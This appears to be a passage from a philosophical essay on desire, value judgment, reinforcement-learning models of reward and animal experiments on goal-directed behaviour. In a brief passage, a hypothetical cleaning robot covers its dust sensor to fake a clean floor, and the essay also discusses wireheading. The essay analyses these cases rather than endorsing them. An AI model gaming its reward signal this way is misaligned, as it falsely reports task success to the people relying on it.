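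Suppose instead that the rope runs through a clamp, and the climber knows he can release it only by squeezing a lever. If he decides to let the man fall, he will squeeze. If the thought of letting him fall merely unnerves him, his hand will go slack as before, and the clamp will hold. So the premises of a practical inference must determine which movement occurs, not just set one off, so that a different belief about the means would have led to a different movement. The model-based agent that switches from the lever to the chain meets this condition, and it can do so without taking its premises to support anything.

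That may still not fully capture the right way for a desire and a belief to cause an act, since a thought can select a movement without any decision. Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, describes experiments by Bernhard Hommel and others in which people first made a movement, such as pulling a lever, that always produced a certain light or noise. Later the light or noise became the signal to move, and people responded faster when it called for the movement that used to produce it than when it called for another. Perceiving an outcome seems to activate the movement that goes with it. In Burnston's view, several possible movements are usually active at once and compete, and deliberate thought influences which one wins but does not settle it. He concludes that no single brain state does everything philosophers expect of an intention. If so,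 there may be no single right way for a desire and a belief to cause an act.

### Wanting without approving

The causal account explains how a desire can produce an act, but its critics think that a bare disposition to act isn't enough to count as a desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason, even in his own eyes, to turn the radios on, because he sees nothing good in doing so.

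Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give the fullest recent answer, in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017). They argue that if the man also believes turning on radios is good in itself, his behaviour is no less bizarre, and he now has a bizarre belief as well. Adding that it *looks* good to him doesn't help either. They conclude that his behaviour is strange because the goal is trivial, and that someone who pursues an absurd goal is still pursuing a goal.

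They also offer cases in which people want things without judging them good. At the start of a long meeting, someone remembers a joke that is offensive and not even funny. He sees nothing good about telling it but still wants to. Pauline, who loves the cinema, wants very much to see a new French film that has divided the critics. She will be glad she went if the film is good, but will consider the evening a terrible waste if it is bad. She has no idea whether it is good, so she suspends judgment about whether seeing it would be good.

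Pauline is a less clear case than she first appears. Someone who wants to buy a lottery ticket doesn't know whether she will be glad of it either, but she may still think the chance is worth having. A defender of the guise of the good could say the same of Pauline. Döring and Eker anticipate part of this reply by stipulating that, if the film is bad, she will get no satisfaction from having found out. But she may still value the chance beforehand. The joke is better evidence, because the man in the meeting doesn't think even the chance of telling it is worth anything.

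Döring and Eker also argue against the version of the thesis on which a desire is an appearance of something as good. Most people want to live long and healthy lives, even while they are asleep and nothing appears to them. The sleeper may be disposed to have such appearances when she wakes, but Döring and Eker answer that the thesis requires her to actually see something as good. They add that an appearance is a poor justification for an act. A woman may still want a new computer after deciding that she has no reason to buy one. If she rejects the appearance, it is hard to see how it could justify her purchase when a plain desire could not.

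Döring and Eker hold that to desire something, a person must be disposed to do what she takes to promote it, and she must not be convinced that she can do nothing to help. Someone who thinks it would have been good if Mozart had lived to be seventy can therefore wish for it but not desire it. They also need to distinguish desires from compulsions, since the man with the radios may just have a mechanical urge that he would gladly lose. They suggest that a desire, unlike an urge, disposes a person to form long-term intentions and fit them into her plans.

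This suggestion is in tension with their complaint that the guise of the good requires too much of dogs and infants. A dog that wants to play ball may have no concept of goodness, but it probably has no long-term plans either. If only planners have desires, the Humean view excludes many of the animals it was supposed to include. A Humean could distinguish a dog's desires from its compulsions more simply, for instance by whether the dog loses interest once it has had enough.

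### The strength of a desire and the strength of a belief

Lewis tried to show that one version of the opposing view contradicts itself. Suppose that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If we measure desires on the same scale, the thesis says that for any proposition A:

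desirability of A = credence that A is good

Lewis called this "desire-as-belief". His simplest argument against it is in his 1996 sequel, and *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) sets it out step by step. The argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that a rational person revises her credences in the standard way, by ruling out the possibilities in which what she has learned is false and keeping the proportions among the rest. The second, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance, is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.

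Suppose she learns A. By Invariance, A is exactly as desirable as before. By desire-as-belief, its desirability must equal her credence that A is good, both before and after. So learning A cannot have changed that credence, which means "A is good" must be probabilistically independent of A. Since the thesis is about all rational people at all times, this independence must hold whatever she might learn.

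Suppose a woman gives a credence of 1/2 to the proposition that her sister is moving back to town and 1/2 to the proposition that it would be good if her sister moved back, and she takes the two to be independent. Each of the four possible combinations then has a credence of 1/4. A friend who knows the sister well tells her, "Either she's moving back, or it would be a good thing if she did." This rules out only the combination in which both propositions are false, so the remaining three now have a credence of 1/3 each, and the two propositions are no longer independent.

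| Possibility | At first | After "A, or A is good" | After learning A as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence that A is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

After talking to her friend, her credence that the move would be good is 2/3, so by desire-as-belief its desirability is also 2/3. If she then learns that her sister is moving, her credence falls to 1/2, because the move alone would be enough to make the friend's remark true. By desire-as-belief, the desirability must also fall to 1/2, but by Invariance, learning that the move will happen leaves its desirability at 2/3. So she can't satisfy desire-as-belief, Invariance and the standard rule for revising beliefs all at once.

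Lewis concluded that desire-as-belief was false. His argument doesn't depend on what "good" means. If "A is good" means "A would satisfy my desires", the numbers are the same, so the result is as much a problem for someone who thinks value depends on desire as for someone who thinks it is objective. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the thesis was never quite the opposite of Hume's view. The thesis is about how a rational person's desires and beliefs match, and they could match without being one state. Smith had explicitly allowed that rationality may require certain desires to go with certain beliefs.

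### Giving up one of the assumptions

Invariance has attracted the most criticism. Lewis was working with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that someone already has is neither welcome nor unwelcome, so its value is 0. Suppose that surviving the day is worth 100 more to someone than not surviving it. If her chances are even, the news that she will survive is worth 50 and the news that she won't is worth −50, because the two values, weighted by their probabilities, must always add up to 0. If she is 99 per cent sure of surviving, the good news is worth only 1 and the bad news −99. Once she is certain of surviving, the good news is worth nothing. Invariance therefore contradicts the theory Lewis was relying on, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out. They find the same idea in Plato's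 *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't already have.

Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a completely specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so anyone evaluating it only has to follow that hypothesis. If pain were the only good and everybody were about to suffer it for ever, that would be a good outcome, even though nobody should believe that pain is good. New information can make the possibility more or less likely but can't change its value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would also have to specify its own goodness, since that is part of what is good. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing in any further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

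*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) keeps both desire-as-belief and Invariance by separating facts from values. It treats each possible world as a pair, a state of the physical facts and a state of the evaluative facts, and assumes that the probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of the two states. Learning a purely physical fact then never changes a belief about what is good. The woman can learn that her sister is moving without changing her mind about whether the move is good, which preserves the independence that Lewis's argument requires.

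Her friend's remark, which mixed fact and value, broke the independence. Bradley and List think that after such a remark we no longer have reason to expect Invariance to hold, because learning one of two correlated propositions can change what a person thinks of the other. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

This is a fair answer to Lewis, but the independence it assumes is not very realistic. People often learn what is good from facts. A child who tries an oyster learns what it tastes like, and this changes her view of whether oysters are worth eating. If her credences were like those in the model, tasting oysters could not change what she thinks is good.

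Another solution denies that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that "good" may work like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. On a theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "It is good that she is moving" means that the speaker approves of the move. When the friend's remark changes the woman's state of mind, it may also change what she means by "good". Her desire then no longer has to match her credence in the proposition to which she gave 1/2, so Lewis's calculation does not apply.

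Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find *some* proposition whose credence equals a given desirability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of ethics provide a proposition that isn't arbitrary. Many philosophers hold, for example, that the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's credences, so which act is right changes with those credences. This dependence on the agent makes disagreement harder to explain. If "good" means "what I approve of", two people who argue about whether the move is good are each describing themselves. Hájek and Pettit reply that such people may assume they are alike, and so take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

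Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the equation with the thesis that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness, and says this is consistent with decision theory. Unlike the equation, this thesis treats goodness as coming in amounts. An operation certain to help a little may have the same expected goodness as one with a small chance of helping enormously, although the first is much more likely to do some good.

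An example from Bradley and Stefánsson shows why amounts of goodness matter. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Your credence that it would be good to save Ann is, say, 0.99, and according to desire-as-belief, that is also how much you want to save her. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save one, so your desire to save both should be about 1.98, but no credence can be higher than 1. To stay within that limit, your credence that it would be good to save Ann would have to be below 0.5, or below about 1/6 with six friends in the water, which is absurd. Expected goodness has no such limit. If saving one person is worth 1 and saving two is worth 2, the desires come out in the right proportion. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a thesis equating desire with expected goodness fits decision theory as long as the content of propositions about value can change with the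 agent's state of mind, a position close to Hájek and Pettit's.

Broome says that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his thesis. A Humean can accept it if "goodness" means, for example, how far a thing would satisfy the person's desires, so the thesis doesn't show that valuing something is judging it good. It does show that, to explain the strength of a desire, such a judgment must cover how much good there is and how likely that good is, so being sure that something is good isn't enough. A value estimate in a learning system does something very close to this.

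### Whether a value estimate is a judgment

The agent that has stored 0.8 for the lever expects a certain amount of reward, and that expectation can be wrong. If the lever gives a reward only half the time, 0.8 is too high. But judging something good takes more than having an estimate that can be wrong. We would normally expect anyone who makes that judgment to have some idea of goodness.

Peter Carruthers takes a position in between. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue, or roughly how good or bad things are for an organism's survival and reproduction, and that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in. When a person considers eating a peach, the parts of her brain that evaluate things respond to the thought with some amount of pleasure, which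 becomes part of how she represents the peach. The person or animal doesn't think of this value as adaptive, but only experiences a quality that comes in degrees. Some value signals, such as those the gut sends when it detects sugar and fat, never become conscious.

If Carruthers is right, Hume was wrong that desires represent nothing, and Smith was wrong about their direction of fit. On his view, a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can, depending on whether its object has the value that the desire represents. Only the resulting intention aims to change the world, except that the urge to move that comes with an emotion does too, though it plays only an indirect part in a decision. Carruthers also rejects the common idea that pleasure is just wanting an experience to continue. Someone who finishes a tedious job is pleased, but she doesn't want to go on finishing it or to start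 another.

This account suits animals well, because a rat can be wrong about the value of a food without having any concept of value. Its weakness is that the standard of correctness may not matter to the agent. Suppose a woman likes a drink with an artificial sweetener that does nothing for her survival. By Carruthers's standard, her desire represents the drink as better than it is. She may know all about the sweetener and reasonably reply that she wanted a sweet drink and got one. People can usually recognize a mistaken judgment of their own and take it back, but her desire is mistaken only by a biological standard.

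Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, has developed the comparison with learning systems furthest. In a 2025 paper, "The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture", he defends valuationism. As his colleague Paul de Font-Reaulx summarizes it, this is the view that minds contain simple, non-conceptual representations of expected value that steer behaviour. Sripada links models of this type to many kinds of choice, including what to buy, how to move, what to pay attention to and how long to deliberate. If he is right, the value premise in all of these choices is a single kind of number, or something in the brain that works like one.

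The simplest account of how such numbers change is temporal-difference learning. It resembles the nudging rule at the lever, except that it also counts the predicted value of the situation to which the agent has moved. The error is:

error = (reward + value of the new situation) − value of the old situation

The learner then moves the value of the old situation in the direction of the error. A mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese gets an unexpected reward of 1, so the value it gives the sound goes up. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons encodes this error.

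So the mouse's value for the sound can be right or wrong, depending on the reward that follows. But the reward itself can't be right or wrong under the rule, which has nothing further to compare it with. Whether the mouse has anything like a judgment about what is worth having therefore depends on what reward is.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning on 1 May 2026, De Font-Reaulx argued that theorists have given reward two incompatible roles. They treat it both as a simple, innate signal that changes value estimates and as what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

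If reward is just the innate signal that food, sex or injury produces, then people who pursue science or love must be doing so to get more such signals. The best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading. People do fall into similar habits, such as scrolling through their phones for hours, but they regard these habits as a problem and can resist them. Other theorists identify reward with achieving whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish. That makes it hard to explain how she acquired such goals. If she learned them, the learning would already have required a reward, but on this view there is no reward until she has goals to achieve.

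De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the two jobs. The agent aims at a quantity he calls basic value, and the reward signal is evidence about it. He compares this to seeing how far away something is. The brain estimates the distance from the signal that light from the object produces on the retina, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

His formal model takes the standard picture of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and adds a hidden parameter, θ, that determines the basic value of each step from one state to another. The agent cannot observe θ. After each step it observes a signal, such as a pleasant taste, whose probability depends on θ, and it revises its credences about θ in the standard way. It then values each state at the average of the state's value under each hypothesis about θ, weighted by its credence in that hypothesis. Broome's expected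 goodness has the same form. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same.

Suppose an animal tries an unfamiliar berry. It thinks such berries are equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so its value estimate is 0.5. Berries worth 1 taste pleasant 80 per cent of the time, and berries worth 0 taste pleasant 20 per cent of the time. This one tastes pleasant. The credence that berries are worth 1 rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and so does the value estimate. If the animal then found out that someone had coated the berry with syrup, which would have made it taste equally pleasant whatever its worth, the taste would no longer be evidence, and the estimate would return to 0.5.

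An agent like this has no reason to wirehead, because pressing the button would only give it misleading evidence. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. In this model, reasoning can also change a desire without a new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

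The agent also does not need to be capable of all this statistical reasoning. De Font-Reaulx notes that, in simple settings, ordinary temporal-difference learning will also arrive at the right values if the signal for each step is correct on average. It fails when the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. The Bayesian version similarly needs evidence that is not systematically misleading and a correct model of how that evidence arises.

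The model does not keep the independence that Bradley and List relied on, because a taste is a fact about the world and it changes the agent's view of what is valuable. Even liking cheese becomes an opinion the agent can drop. This makes the model more like the child with the oyster, and it suggests that a value estimate can be closer to a judgment than Hume would have allowed.

If valuing an end is holding an opinion, it is unclear what the opinion is about. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that he isn't committed to there being real values in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and says we can explain everything Kurt does by what he represents as holy, even if nothing is. But if nothing is holy, it is hard to see how Kurt's experiences could be evidence. The proof that the agent will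 arrive at the right values assumes that θ has a true value, and nothing in the world would give it one. De Font-Reaulx treats what makes a value estimate accurate as a further question. For an animal, one possible answer is Carruthers's adaptive value.

### A reward function that learning cannot correct

At the same symposium, Sripada argued in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that an agent of this general type cannot correct its most basic aims. A designer or biology must specify the reward function before any learning starts. An agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes can pick grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always go for the cheese. Learning cannot change this, because learning is getting better at obtaining what the reward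 function rewards.

Sripada argues that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for what it does, because it can't knowingly and competently do good instead and can't learn its way to a better reward function. His argument applies to artificial agents with such an architecture. It also applies to human beings if they have one, which he calls an open empirical question.

He considers several solutions. Making the agent's world larger or its choices partly random wouldn't help, since neither changes its goals. Engineers could let the agent learn its reward function, but they would then need a fixed higher-level reward function to rank the ones it might learn. They could also give it an abstract aim, such as "Do whatever morality requires", and let it work out the details. But another agent could start with "Do whatever your selfish interests require", and moral reasoning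 would not sway it.

Sripada allows that people can acquire new interests. In his example, a boy comes to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company. The team then becomes rewarding in itself. Only the innate likings from which such attachments grow are fixed.

Part of the argument is true by definition. By "competently", Sripada means without mistakes, and the reward function provides the standard for what counts as a mistake. An agent that knew all about cheese and still took the grapes would have made a mistake by that standard. The theory can only describe such an agent as mistaken, which doesn't show that the agent is impossible. The claim that learning can't replace its own standard is more substantial.

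Sripada also discusses a reply that resembles de Font-Reaulx's proposal, though he doesn't mention that proposal. In Bayesian learning, the credences a person starts with matter less and less as evidence comes in, so perhaps an agent's initial aims would too. Sripada answers that credences correspond to value estimates, which do improve with learning. The reward function corresponds instead to the goal of having accurate credences, and evidence doesn't change that goal.

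De Font-Reaulx can accept this comparison. In his model, views about what is valuable are credences, so learning can improve them, and he agrees that basic value itself never changes. His agent could start out treating cheese as the best thing there is and later discover that it isn't. But the agent needs some assumption about how signals relate to value before it can learn from them. If it takes sweetness as a sign of value, and none of its hypotheses allow sweetness to mislead, it will grow more confident in the wrong answer. So both accounts keep something fixed, which for Sripada is what the agent wants and for de Font-Reaulx is basic value together with what the agent will accept as evidence about it.

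The two accounts make different predictions about the robot with the dust sensor. Suppose the robot discovers that a covered sensor reports no dust however dirty the floor is. If the sensor's report is its reward in Sripada's sense, the robot now has an excellent reason to keep the sensor covered. If it treats the report as evidence about how clean the floor is, and can consider that the report may be wrong, it should uncover the sensor and go back to cleaning. This second robot may still have no concept of goodness, but it can find out that something it was pursuing was not worth pursuing.

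## What experiments on animals show

A rat can also discover that something it has been working for is not worth having, and psychologists use such discoveries to test what rats know about their own actions. The test grew out of an older dispute. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* recounts that early theorists such as Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull held that an animal learns only to connect a situation with a movement. Food that follows the movement strengthens the connection, but the animal doesn't learn that the movement produces food. Edward Tolman and others replied that rats have detailed expectations about what their actions lead to. If Thorndike was right, a rat has no consequence premise. Watching a hungry rat press a lever for pellets can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict that it will press.

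### A food that has become sickening

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a case in which the theories make different predictions. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, they made one of the foods sickening by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea. For the experimental group this was the food they had pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food. When the rats got the lever back, with no food delivered, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

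Each part of this design rules out a simpler explanation. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have stopped pressing because a press had brought them something disgusting. Making the rats ill somewhere else kept them from connecting the lever itself with nausea. The free food tested whether illness makes rats sluggish or puts them off the whole place. If it did, the control rats should have slowed down just as much, because they had also been ill and had come to dislike a food they knew from training.

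In the first of the two experiments, the foods came on separate days, so the rats might have connected one food with the surroundings on days when pressing the lever produced food, and those surroundings might now have reminded them of something disgusting. The second experiment gave the same result even though the foods alternated strictly within each session, so that both went with the same surroundings. Adams and Dickinson also checked whether the control rats simply had a weaker aversion. When they later let the rats relearn the task, the two aversions were about equally strong.

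The rats learned in one place that pressing a lever brought a certain food, and in another that this food made them sick. They then pressed the lever less, even though they had never become ill after pressing it. This is hard to explain if food merely strengthens a connection between the lever and a movement.

### What the act adds

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, whereas a contingency test changes whether the act makes any difference to getting it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure for a contingency test, in which a rat learns to press for food, then also gets the food without pressing, and comes to press less.

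Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the standard measure of how much an act contributes:

ΔP = P(reward | act) − P(reward | no act)

Suppose food follows a press 20 per cent of the time and never comes otherwise. ΔP is then 0.2. If the experimenter also gives free food 20 per cent of the time when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows presses as often as before, so a rule that strengthens pressing whenever food follows it doesn't predict that the rat will slow down.

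A rat might also slow down because the free food has filled it up. Experimenters can control for this by training the rat to perform two acts for two different foods, then giving away only one of the foods. A rat that was full would perform both acts less, while one that had learned what each act contributes would mainly give up the act whose food now comes free.

Neither test quite shows that the rat understands its press as a cause. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) criticize researchers who assume that if an animal's behaviour changes with its motivation, the animal must know that it is intervening in the world. People expect rain when a barometer falls, but they know that pushing the needle down won't bring any. A rat could similarly expect food after a press without understanding that the press produces it. The contingency test makes this less likely, since pressing declines even though free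 food leaves that expectation intact.

Liljeholm thinks that multiplying an outcome's probability by its worth, as the model-based agent does, leaves out something important about agency. In one hypothetical cage, the left lever usually gives food and the right lever usually gives water. In another, both levers give the same mixture of the two. If an animal is equally hungry and thirsty, all four levers have the same expected value. After a large dry meal, the animal wants water, and switching levers can help it get water only in the first cage. So it is useful to remember what each lever does even while the levers are equally good.

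### The effect of long practice

Adams reported in 1982 that rats with far more training kept pressing the lever after he had made the food sickening. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens the link between the lever and the movement until seeing the lever is enough to trigger a press.

Dickinson has suggested a more specific cause. A rat that presses at a high, steady rate hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press. It therefore lacks the experience to estimate the second probability in the formula for ΔP, and loses track of the difference its pressing makes. Rats that have two responses to choose from during training regularly make one and not the other, and they remain sensitive to devaluation even after long practice, which fits this suggestion.

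If overtraining has this effect on rats, whether a rat acts for reasons can depend on how much training it has had. The same rat may make the same movement at the same lever throughout, but a premise about the consequence of pressing that guides it early in training later plays no part in what it does.

Psychologists expected to find the same change in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that, among 31 participants, those who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had practised for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect, two of them replications of Tricomi's study.

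| Task | People | Practice compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture, in the same people |
| Press keys for M&Ms and corn chips (New York) | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average |
| Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average |

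In the first experiment, the experimenters devalued one shock by disconnecting the equipment from that wrist. On average, people cut their responses to the signal for that shock by 74 per cent, and their responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. Longer training did not reliably change this. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most practice were no more rigid than those with the least. In the other three experiments, a model in which training made no difference fitted the data about four times as well as one in which it did.

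These failures don't show that people can't form habits. One diary study found that a new habit takes 66 days on average to form. Tricomi's participants also did the task inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. The people in the replications, by contrast, heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported success with a phone game, in which longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who got more training and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed.

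Both studies complicate the idea that habits come from the stored values of a model-free learner. De Wit and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who relied more on model-based learning did better on devaluation tests, as the theory predicts, but the strength of model-free learning was unrelated to performance. In the phone study, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning with *goal-directed* behaviour.

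Failure on a devaluation test is also hard to interpret. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or she may have an ordinary habit and be bad at using what she knows to override it. De Wit and colleagues think the second explanation may account for much of what earlier studies found in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that an agent uses a consequence premise than failing it is evidence that the agent has none.

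### Finding out what a food is worth

A person who falls ill after eating oysters may order them again a month later and discover only when the plate arrives that they revolt her. Something similar seems to happen in rats. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill once. When the rats next had the chance to press, only those that had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime pressed less. If the illness had taught the rats that sugar water predicts sickness, the others should have pressed less too. (Adams and Dickinson had paired the food with illness several times, so their rats had eaten it again after first becoming ill.) Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, because the animal learns what the outcome is worth by consuming it.

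Changes in hunger and thirst have a similar effect. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed no more than they pulled. Other rats, which had earlier received both foods while thirsty with no lever or chain in the cage, pressed much more than they pulled.

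The rats in the first group were thirsty and had learned that the lever gave them something to drink. A person in their position would conclude that the lever was the better choice. The rats lacked the premise that sugar water is especially good when one is thirsty, and they evidently couldn't work it out. Rats that had learned that premise away from the lever used it at the lever without further training. So rats can combine a value with a consequence, but they seem unable to infer the value.

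This fits de Font-Reaulx's proposal that a pleasant taste is evidence of what something is worth. But his dieter can also change her mind about a doughnut by reading how many calories it contains, while the rat at the lever has to taste the food to change how much it values it.

An animal can even value a food differently at one step towards it than at the next. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The sequence earned water at first, and then sugar water for one session. Half the rats received an illness-inducing injection straight after that session, and half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. Both groups had performed each act about equally often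 and had learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second act within two seconds of the first.

The next day, the rats were tested without sugar or water. Those that had become ill straight away performed the second act less often than the others, but the first act just as often. When the experimenters later delivered sugar water again, these rats soon cut back on both acts. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after training, and half then tasted the sugar again. These rats performed the first act less often in the test, but tasting the sugar had no further effect on the second act.

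Aristotle's cloak-maker reasons back from the cloak to the first thing he needs. If he decided he didn't want a cloak, he would have no reason to take any of the steps. But the rats kept taking a first step whose only use was to make the second one produce food, even as they took the second less and less often. Balleine and colleagues propose two processes to explain this. A Pavlovian process attaches motivation to whatever predicts the food, and near the food it responds to the change at once. Further away, the rat relies on the value it has learned from eating the food.

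Their explanation also accounts for an apparent exception. Robert Rescorla had found that after a single illness, rats performed the act that had earned the food paired with the illness less often, without tasting that food again. His rats could reach the food without first pushing open a panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain came close to the end of the sequence. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, pushing the panel came last, and rats did it less after the illness even when they kept pressing the lever.

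A rat trained when hungry and tested when full will press for pellets as eagerly as before but then not open the flap to collect them, which makes it difficult to say what the rat wants. On Smith's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. The rat's pressing therefore suggests that it wants the pellets, but its behaviour at the flap suggests that it does not. Opening the flap adjusts immediately to the change in hunger, but may be poor evidence of practical reasoning if a Pavlovian process is responsible. Pressing provides better evidence, since it adjusts only when the rat has learned the pellets' new value.

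### The salt experiment

Sometimes the value of a taste changes for an animal without the animal tasting it again. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge worked with rats that had never been short of salt. Now and then a small metal stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats quickly came to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that make the body react as if it were severely short of salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

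The rats had never experienced salt as pleasant, so a stored record of past rewards could not explain why they approached. An experiment in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* used the same precaution. Once the rats needed salt, they did not taste any until after the crucial test. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes an earlier version in which rats learned to associate either a bitter or a sour taste with salt. When they first needed salt, they preferred the taste they had learned to associate with it, even in plain water.

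Dayan explains both kinds of result by proposing that the brain has two systems for evaluating things. One is hard-wired. It evaluates food and drink by the body's present state and is triggered by anything that calls the food to mind. The other learns from experience. In his model, the hard-wired system contributes less the longer the gap between a cue and the food, so it affects the last act in a sequence more than the first. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* similarly proposes that innate circuits can respond to a prediction that salt is about to arrive, but that such predictions fade rapidly when the salt is still a few seconds or a few extra steps away.

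Distance may not be the only factor. A lack of salt can kill, so an innate response to it would help an animal survive. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, animals that have learned to work for salt work harder for it the first time they are short of it, with no chance to relearn its value. If so, a rat may be born with some value premises about salt, while it has to learn similar ones about sugar water.

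Robinson and Berridge's result is striking evidence about value, but it doesn't show rats using an action as a means to an end. Gnawing the stick didn't produce salt, and the rats had no reason to expect that it would. The thirsty rats at the lever, by contrast, knew what pressing it produced, but the change in their bodies had not changed how they valued that outcome.

### Storing food and saving tools

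The animals described so far acted on a need they already had. In 2007 Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested whether western scrub-jays, which hide food and retrieve it later, can provide for a need they don't yet have. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers to hide another. The experimenters fed jays one food before letting them hide food, then fed some of them the other food before letting them retrieve what they had hidden. At retrieval, these birds would want the food they had been tired of while hiding. On the first trial they hid food according to their current appetite. After going through the cycle once, they hid more of the food they would want later.

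The change after one round suggests that retrieving the food taught the birds something, much as tasting teaches the rat. It is less clear whether they imagined being hungry for it. Critics also point out that jays specialize in hiding food and may have a memory adapted to this task that they can't use for anything else.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath avoided that problem in 2017 by testing ravens on tasks that ravens don't do in the wild. According to *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind 2018), the birds first learned to drop a stone into a box for food, and to give a bottle cap to a person for food. They also handled several other objects that never earned them anything. They then had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, at a time when they couldn't use it. They could use it 15 minutes later in some tests and 17 hours later in another. The ravens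 chose correctly far more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. They also passed up a small piece of food to take the stone or the cap.

Lind then showed that a simulated animal with no ability to imagine the future would do much the same. It stores a number for performing each act on each thing, and another for the value of the thing itself. After each step it adjusts both, as in temporal-difference learning, by moving each a fifth of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the value of the thing now present.

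The second number lets the stone gain value from the box. Suppose the large reward is worth 6 and the box starts with a value of 0. After the raven's first success, the box has a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the raven brings the stone to the box, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, although it is not itself food. (These figures leave out a small amount that Lind subtracts for each act.) With enough repetition, the stone's value approaches 6. The small piece of food is worth only 2, so the simulated raven prefers the stone, and because its memories last, a delay of 17 hours hardly affects this preference.

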